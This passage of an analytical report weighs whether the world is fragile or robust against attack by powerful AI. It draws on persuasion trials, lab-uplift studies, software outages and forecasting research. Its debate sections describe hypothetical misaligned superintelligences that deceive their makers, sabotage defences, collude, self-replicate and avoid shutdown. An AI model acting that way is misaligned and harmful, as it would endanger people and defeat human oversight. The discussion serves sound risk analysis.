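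So laws have weaknesses that a search can find, probably many. But most loopholes do their harm over years, as lost revenue or unfair advantage, which leaves time to respond. Some do no lasting harm. Schneier's *Everything Is Hackable* (2023) mentions the curved hockey stick, which began as a hack and made the game more exciting. A loophole would better support the fragile-world view if an AI, or a company using one, could lawfully gain money and influence through it faster than governments could react.

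### Markets

Traders have searched financial markets for weaknesses for centuries, and using a weakness there tends to remove it. Suppose a share is worth $1 more than its price, and every million shares that a trader buys raises the price by 10 cents. If he buys *q* million and pays the final price for all of them, his profit in millions of dollars is

*q* × (1 − 0.1*q*).

He earns the most, $2.5 million, by buying 5 million shares, which removes half of the mispricing. If he or his rivals buy 10 million, the mispricing is gone. A software exploit doesn't weaken with use like this, and keeps working until somebody notices and fixes the flaw.

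In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 patterns that academics had reported as predicting share returns. The returns from trading on these patterns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. About 26% of the original effect may never have been real. McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest of the decline to investors who read the research and traded on it.

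This is good evidence that easy profits are scarce, and a new AI trader would compete with rivals that also use AI. It is weaker evidence that markets are hard to disrupt, because nobody earns money by removing a weakness that only causes damage. On 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down by about 4% fell another 5% or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The exchanges then introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares.

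Markets are also easier to attack when someone has promised to follow an exact rule. In 1992 the British government had promised to keep the pound above a fixed value against the German mark. Anyone could see that its reserves were limited, so speculators sold pounds until the government abandoned the promise. The hedge fund manager George Soros made about a billion dollars. The British economy recovered within a few years.

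### Minds

People have long looked for weaknesses in each other. The Nintil essay points out that marketing is legal and very profitable, so commercial pressure should already have uncovered most of the strong techniques. Its author would take superhuman manipulation more seriously if anyone had discovered a method that worked surprisingly well. Large trials can now test this to some extent.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations moved them by 9.4 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. After a month, 36%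 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

This work included a search for better arguments. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, chose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, but it added only about 0.6 points to models that leading companies had already tuned. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. The models did best when they packed the conversation with checkable claims. The search made the models more persuasive, but it found nothing like the ring of stones that defeats KataGo. It was also narrow, comparing only a dozen or so replies at a time.

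AI has since overtaken expert persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI and humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had three weeks' notice, but AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. After two sessions practising against the same AI, the debaters still lost by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, so its advantage seems to come from the volume of information.

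These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

Actions may matter more than opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Signatures rose mainly among people who already sympathized with the cause, so the AI often prompted people to act on their existing views.

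Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The trials contradict the broader idea that skilled persuaders are already near the limit of persuasion, but they don't refute the prediction, because people sacrifice very little by signing a petition or, as in the fourth of the 2026 experiments, giving away part of a £1 bonus.

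Minds can also be patched to some extent. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Telling them which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. An attacker who expected the warning might find ways around it, but it is easier to deliver than most software fixes.

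A campaign would also have to get people to take part. If one adult in ten sat through a conversation like those in the trials, and their views shifted by an average of 12.9 points, the national average would move by about 1.3 points. That might matter in a close vote held soon afterwards, but after five to ten months the shift would be down to about 0.2 points. Trial participants were paid, and all three teams led by Hackenburg doubt that many people would take part without pay.

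Averages are much less informative about an attack that needs only one person, such as an employee with the right password, because the attacker can approach many people and succeed with whoever is easiest to persuade. None of these trials measured how many people an AI could talk into something dangerous.

### Living populations

Parasites attack living things through a search that nobody directs. Their offspring vary at random, and the variants that infect hosts best leave the most descendants. This process requires no understanding of the host, and it has run in vast numbers of parasites at once for billions of years.

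Hosts are hard targets partly because they differ. Suppose each infected host passes a parasite on to *R* others in a population where all hosts are alike. Now suppose there are *n* equally common types of host and the parasite can infect only one of them. Only one contact in *n* then leads to an infection, so each case causes *R*/*n* new cases, and the outbreak dies out if

*n* > *R*.

If *R* is 3, four types are enough. Real populations need more, because real parasites often infect several types and can adapt to new ones. Farmers have long known that uniform crops suffer more disease. In *Does genetic diversity limit disease spread in natural host populations?* (2012), Kayla King and Curtis Lively reviewed the evidence and found that variety can reduce the spread of parasites in nature too, with some of the best evidence coming from water fleas. They also found that nobody knew how much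 variety a population needs, and proposed looking for such thresholds.

The Irish potato is a well-known example of a uniform target. By the 1840s much of Ireland's poor population lived on a single variety, the Lumper. Farmers grew it by replanting pieces of potato, so the plants were nearly identical genetically. Potato blight, a disease new to Europe, arrived in 1845 and ruined several harvests. About a million people died and at least another million emigrated. The crop's uniformity explains why it failed, but not why so many people died. Blight also destroyed crops elsewhere in Europe, where far fewer people died because they had more to eat besides potatoes. Historians also blame the British government's inadequate relief for the deaths in Ireland.

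Variety doesn't help if no variant can resist the attack. Wild American chestnuts differed from one another, but an imported fungus still killed three to four billion of them in the first half of the twentieth century.

In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to get rid of the country's rabbits, the nearest thing to a deliberate attack on a whole species in the wild. At first the virus killed almost every rabbit it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become more common, because a rabbit that lives longer spreads the virus to more rabbits, and the surviving rabbits became more resistant. The population fell by hundreds of millions, but Australia still has rabbits. This kind of recovery takes generations, and most of the population dies before it is complete. The rabbits' survival is also weaker evidence about a planned attack, since natural selection favors parasites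 that spread, whatever the effect on the host.

### Physical work

Knowing how to do something is not the same as being able to do it, which matters when an AI has to rely on people for physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off.

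In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

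So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The models are also more than a year old, and someone with laboratory training could probably have used them better. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a person working alone would have had to obtain without attracting attention.

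Physical work allows far fewer trials than software testing. Participants had 39 sessions of four hours, and a failed attempt could waste days, while a tester can run a small program thousands of times in a second. Robots and better simulations would narrow the difference, but they can't shorten steps that depend on how fast cells grow or concrete sets.

### Where software runs the rest

The objection that the world isn't software is strongest for things people do by judgment or by hand. It is weaker where one program controls many different things, because the program runs as identical copies and its effects are immediate. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems the same morning, though these organizations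 had very little in common except the program.

NotPetya, a destructive program that the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military, spread in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. It could rebuild its network records only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server before the attack.

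These cases give some support to both sides. A single flaw stopped a large part of world shipping or air travel within hours, as we would expect in a fragile world. But staff went back to pen and paper, and most services returned within days or weeks. Recovery depended on people who could work without the software, and organizations that automate further may have fewer of them.

Markets and laws can themselves be written as software. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into the DAO, a fund on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that was run by a program instead of managers. An attacker found a flaw in the program and moved about $50 million into an account he controlled. There was no judge to decide whether the investors had meant to allow this. Ethereum's users eventually made that judgment themselves and agreed to rewrite the network's records to return the money.

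The same is starting to happen with minds. People differ, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of them talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that the companies behind the chatbots could tilt debates by deciding which positions a model will argue for. An attacker who could alter one widely used model would reach all its users without finding and engaging each one.

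### Buterin and his critics

The most direct argument about whether such attacks could add up to catastrophe concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence wins the trust of its makers and the US government, then wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied in July, accepting the story up to the attack for the sake of argument. He examined the tools the AI would have (biology, hacking and persuasion) and judged its victory "far from a slam dunk".

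His main reason was that a world with enough wealth to arm an attacker also has enough to protect everyone else. He wrote that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He preferred measures that make everyone harder to hurt over a central authority that hunts for threats, because a powerful AI could take over that authority and use it to attack.

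In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that real events would be messier than his scenario, that slower AI progress would leave more time for defences, and that careful preparation could foil any particular plan. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then for that preparation to happen. If the only superintelligences were misaligned, only they would build the sensors and filters, and they would sabotage the ones that mattered.

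Abram Demski argued in the discussion there that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any we can think of, so finding faults in the methods we have thought of proves little. He also argued that the defences would come from AI systems allied with the attacker.

The argument that an AI could find a better plan is right that failing to find a weakness is poor evidence that none exists. People played KataGo for years without finding the ring attack. But the argument assumes that a winning plan exists, which is the point in dispute. It is strongest for software, where an attacker can search in private, and weaker where a plan depends on untested physical steps, because experiments take time and people may notice them. The Nintil essay adds that we can foresee an AI's broad aims, such as getting resources and protecting itself, even if its methods surprise us.

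Demski's argument about who runs the defences is harder to answer. Buterin's case depends on having many independent defenders and many kinds of protection. If one AI system, or several similar ones, designs and operates all the defences, the world resembles a single program with many copies. Demski doubted that even hundreds of AI companies would give much protection, since they would train their systems by similar methods on similar data. Experiments found that at least five strong Go programs shared one weakness, which is some evidence for this.

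Other commenters questioned how complete the control would be. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, thought a six-month lead would make little difference when installing physical infrastructure takes years. He suggested that staff at the AI company could ask the AI and a group of human experts for their 50 most promising defences, compare the lists, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted people would agree on what counted as suspicious. Lukas Finnveden, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expected several misaligned systems to cooperate. Another commenter thought one of them might get a better deal by helping humanity against the others.

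These replies don't settle the disagreement about human institutions. The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to the pessimists, because OpenAI resumed testing three days after the first warning, and some to Davidson, because Hugging Face shut the intruders out.

An AI might also win without finding any special weakness. The Nintil author, who rejects more exotic plans, still thinks that something like a large company whose staff shared their thoughts, forgot nothing and worked a hundred times faster would threaten humanity given enough time. It could earn money, hire people who did not know whom they were working for, and build factories. None of this requires a fragile world, so someone can reject the comparison with software entirely and still think that powerful AI is dangerous.

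### Making the world harder to break

Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing from the robust-world side, distrust policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a few suppliers become single points of failure. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover, through many separate defenders and protections that help whatever form the threat takes. They think most of the work of preventing attacks lies outside the AI model, for instance in email filters that stop fraudulent messages regardless of who wrote them.

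Kokotajlo objected to relying on such measures, arguing that some threats have no good passive defence. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since nobody could wear armour all day. Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time. He asked in the same discussion why, before chatbots began encouraging delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them.

Cost is another problem. Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed the Nintil essay, compared resilience to raising the barriers along every road to deal with dangerous self-driving cars, when building safer cars would be cheaper. The author agreed that this was generally true, but replied that somebody will build an unsafe car sooner or later. If a misaligned AI could easily take over the world, so could the owner of an obedient one.

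If Demski is right about similar training, adding more AI companies would not by itself provide the variety these proposals need. Defenders would also have to use systems built in different ways, keep some equipment off shared networks, and employ people who can run essential services by hand.

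## Forecasts, and why observation has not settled the dispute

Buterin and Kokotajlo still disagreed widely at the end of their exchange, although each understood the other's case. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, found much the same thing in a structured experiment.

### An eight-week argument

In 2022 the Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting events a year or two ahead. Some readers suspected that the two groups had not argued for long enough, or that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for worry. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second attempt, which ran for eight weeks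 in April and May 2023.

Twenty-two people who already disagreed about the risk from AI took part in the study. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The two groups debated online whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group and tried to summarize that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

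| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI outdoes people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
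| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because each side could accurately list the other's best arguments. Values don't explain much either. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examined what leading optimists and pessimists said on a popular podcast, and likewise found that they differed mainly about causes and predictions.

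### How hard a catastrophe would be to cause

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about what goals it would have, how soon it would far surpass people, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult.

On the last point, sceptics stressed how widely people are spread. One mentioned Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 in the Canadian Arctic that outsiders can reach only by air or sea. Another estimated that if only the rural subsistence farmers of Papua New Guinea survived, more than seven million people would remain. Concerned participants replied that an AI could first spend years winning public favour and building a world in which hardly anyone lived out of reach. One thought an AI need only be able to find and exploit software flaws at a superhuman level, copy itself, and get hold of a biological weapon. AI systems have since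 come much closer to the first ability, but this is little evidence about the other two.

The difficulty of reaching remote survivors accounts for only part of the gap. Dividing the forecast of existential catastrophe by the forecast of 60% deaths gives a rough idea of how often each group thought such a disaster would become permanent. The result is about 12% for the sceptics and 63% for the concerned, a fivefold difference. On whether the disaster would happen at all, they differed by a factor of 32. (Medians don't divide exactly, and a slow extinction would not fit the five-year limit.)

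That factor of 32 mixes two questions, whether an AI would try to cause such harm and whether it would succeed. None of the main forecasts separated them, so the study gives no direct estimate of how fragile either side thinks the world is. The concerned group put deliberate misuse at 0.5%, a small part of their total, so most of their worry was about AI systems with goals of their own rather than people using AI to attack an easy target. Few people want extinction, however, so the low figure is compatible with a fragile world.

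The groups also disagreed about which outcome needs explaining. Sceptics listed the steps that would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right to prevent one. This choice can change the estimate greatly, even when none of the assumed numbers looks extreme. If catastrophe requires six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 1.6%. If survival requires six independent safeguards, each 90% reliable, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. When one sceptic said that reality is too complex to follow such plans, a concerned participant asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" The robust-world view needs an answer, and the best one is that variety and friction obstruct an attacker's plans in particular, which is a claim about how the world works and not just about how hard it is to predict.

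### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. The best they found was a conclusion by METR, or a similar organization, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise the forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it 25% and would come down to about 23% if it did not happen. For a typical pair, learning whether it happened would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

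Each group trusted its own kind of expert. Sceptics would learn most from superforecasters changing their minds. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would be greatly reassured, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their own estimates at all.

Participants also disagreed about whether an event should raise or lower their estimates. One question asked about two incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. When asked to think for about an hour, participants gave a median of 17%, lower than their median if the incidents never happened. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A participant could reasonably see such incidents either as evidence of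 danger or as a warning that would make people act.

### What the forecasts can show

The study is good evidence that informed people can argue carefully for weeks and still disagree widely. It does not show what informed people in general believe, because the researchers chose participants for their disagreement. We also don't know whether anyone can forecast accurately to 2100. Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years.

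Forecasters have already underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems did it in 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the AI benchmark results that later occurred. These errors weaken many sceptics' argument that 2100 is too early for dangerous AI, but they do not affect the sceptics' point about people in remote places.

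In 2025 the Institute began regularly surveying a larger group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In one question, experts chose which of three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 was most likely: slow, moderate or rapid. They could not reject all three, so the answers don't show how many expected progress slower than the "slow" scenario. The answers also concern how capable AI will become, and the two sides of this dispute may well agree about that.

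Surveys can sound more alarming than they are because of how they define catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. But $100 billion in damage, about ten times the estimated cost of NotPetya, was enough to count as a catastrophe. A world that often suffered losses of that size could still be robust in the sense relevant to this report.

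A single percentage can also hide how much of it reflects ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with one side that certainly has a star and three more that might. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and the paper proposes reporting both numbers. Someone placing a bet still has to settle on one, but reporting the range is more honest in a dispute like this one. Part of the gap between 0.12% and 20% may come from sceptics counting only the dangers they can demonstrate, while concerned participants also count those they can't rule out.

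### Quiet years and contained breaches

Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) explains why observation can't easily settle the dispute. One successful attack proves a system insecure, but years without one don't prove it secure, because an attack may still come. The claim that thieves will guess a certain password therefore can't be refuted unless it comes with a deadline. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and a critic could still call this luck. The claim that thieves *can* guess it can't be refuted either, because nobody can observe that something is impossible.

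As a result, people keep adding precautions to the list of security requirements as new attacks appear, but no observation leads them to remove any. Someone with 100 accounts who followed the usual advice to use a separate random password for each would have to memorize the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi.

The fragile-world view is especially hard to test by observation, because its supporters can attribute a calm year to luck or say that no AI was yet capable enough. Herley criticizes security claims that begin "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can show that the condition has been met. Claims about "a sufficiently capable optimizer" have the same problem.

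The robust-world view is easier to refute in principle, because a catastrophe would disprove it. Without one, its supporters can describe every breach as contained. Hugging Face shut the intruders out, for example, and most services recovered from the CrowdStrike failure within days. One sceptic in the Institute's study compared humanity to an immune system, and said that an AI doing something bad would therefore not be enough to raise the forecast. Recoveries are evidence of robustness, but surviving nine attacks does not show that the world would survive a tenth.

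Some events fit both views. A sceptic cited the Y2K scare, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, as a predicted disaster that did not happen. But programmers had spent years fixing the code, so the lack of a disaster may mean that the danger was small or that the repairs worked.

Years without a catastrophe provide some evidence if each side gives a number. Suppose the concerned group's 20% were spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. The yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 0.3%, compared with about 0.0016% on the sceptics' figure. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would, after ten years without a catastrophe, still give the concerned group's forecast a 49.3% chance. A catastrophe in any given year would be nearly 200 times as likely under that forecast, but this evidence would come too late to be useful. If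 the danger begins only when AI passes some level of ability, the years before then provide no evidence either way.

Herley proposes stating in advance what would prove a claim wrong. The question about METR does this for part of the dispute. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This works for browsers because people survive each counterexample and can fix the flaw.

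### Imagining the worst

When evidence is short, people fall back on scenarios. Schneier's security mindset consists largely of imagining failures, but his *Worst-Case Thinking* (Schneier 2010) criticizes the habit of imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. This habit ignores the costs of acting and assumes that a proposal's supporters must prove disaster impossible. It can also justify opposite policies, since a nuclear power plant may melt down if we build it, and society may run short of power and collapse if we don't.

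US Vice President Dick Cheney, for example, reportedly said that even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping Al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty (*Nightmare Scenario*, Risk Management Magazine, 2012). If the response should be proportional to the risk, this is a hundred times too much.

Schneier's warning applies to parts of the fragile-world case. A list of ways an AI might take over is not evidence that any of them would succeed, and adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less probable. The warning applies less well to the general argument, which relies on searchers regularly finding what testers missed, in experiments and in real software.

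Several readers of Schneier's essay thought he had gone too far. One pointed to the oil well then leaking out of control in the Gulf of Mexico, the kind of event the industry had dismissed as unthinkable. Another argued that nobody has a probability distribution for nearly unique events, and that inventing one is worse than admitting ignorance.

The strongest reply is that some harms can't be undone. Waiting to see which threats are real works for card fraud, but after an extinction there would be nobody left to respond, so waiting for proof is risky. The case for caution also doesn't need a high probability. A 1% chance of losing 60% of eight billion people is 48 million expected deaths, and a measure that removed a tenth of that risk would save 4.8 million lives on average. One participant in the Institute's study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of such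 a disaster. Sceptics were more likely than concerned participants to name caution about unlikely but extreme dangers as one of the best arguments for worry.

But this calculation answers Schneier's objection only if it includes the chance that the precaution works and the harm it might do. A reader of the essay gave the example of a comet strike, which would cause almost total loss but makes little sense to prepare for if no preparation would help. Precautions against AI could also concentrate power or delay useful defences, as Buterin feared. Schneier adds that people who propose a change should have to justify it, and here the companies building ever more capable AI are proposing the change.

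### What each side gets to see

The two sides also learn from different samples. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 companies are broken into during a year, and ten close as a result. Security consultants who are called in only after break-ins see one company in 100 close. An economist studying all the companies finds that break-ins closed one in 10,000. Both figures are correct, but neither the consultants nor the economist learn what would have happened if a much better attacker had tried.

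Memory exaggerates the disagreement over how fragile the world is. Schneier's *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* describes the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A security consultant can easily remember break-ins, while an economic historian will think of cities and currencies that recovered. The historian's examples also can't include human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it, so the long human record can't be used in the ordinary way to show that extinction is rare.

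The Institute's concerned participants also drew on a different history from the sceptics. They thought of the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents, while the sceptics thought of technologies that spread slowly and predictions of doom that failed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that sceptics need less theory because history is on their side, and that anyone who predicts a break with the past must explain why it will happen. Another replied that needing an explanation doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that AI safety researchers have a motive to believe their own arguments, which make their work tremendously important.

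Superforecasters have to guard against a bias toward expecting little change. They built their reputations on questions that stayed open for an average of 214 days, and over such short periods that expectation is often right. The Institute recruited the concerned participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, so it drew on people who already found the arguments persuasive.

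Each side could correct for this by studying the other's cases. Security specialists could count how many breaches did lasting damage, as Florêncio and Herley did for ordinary users. Economists and historians could ask how often a recovery depended on luck, as Maersk's did after NotPetya.
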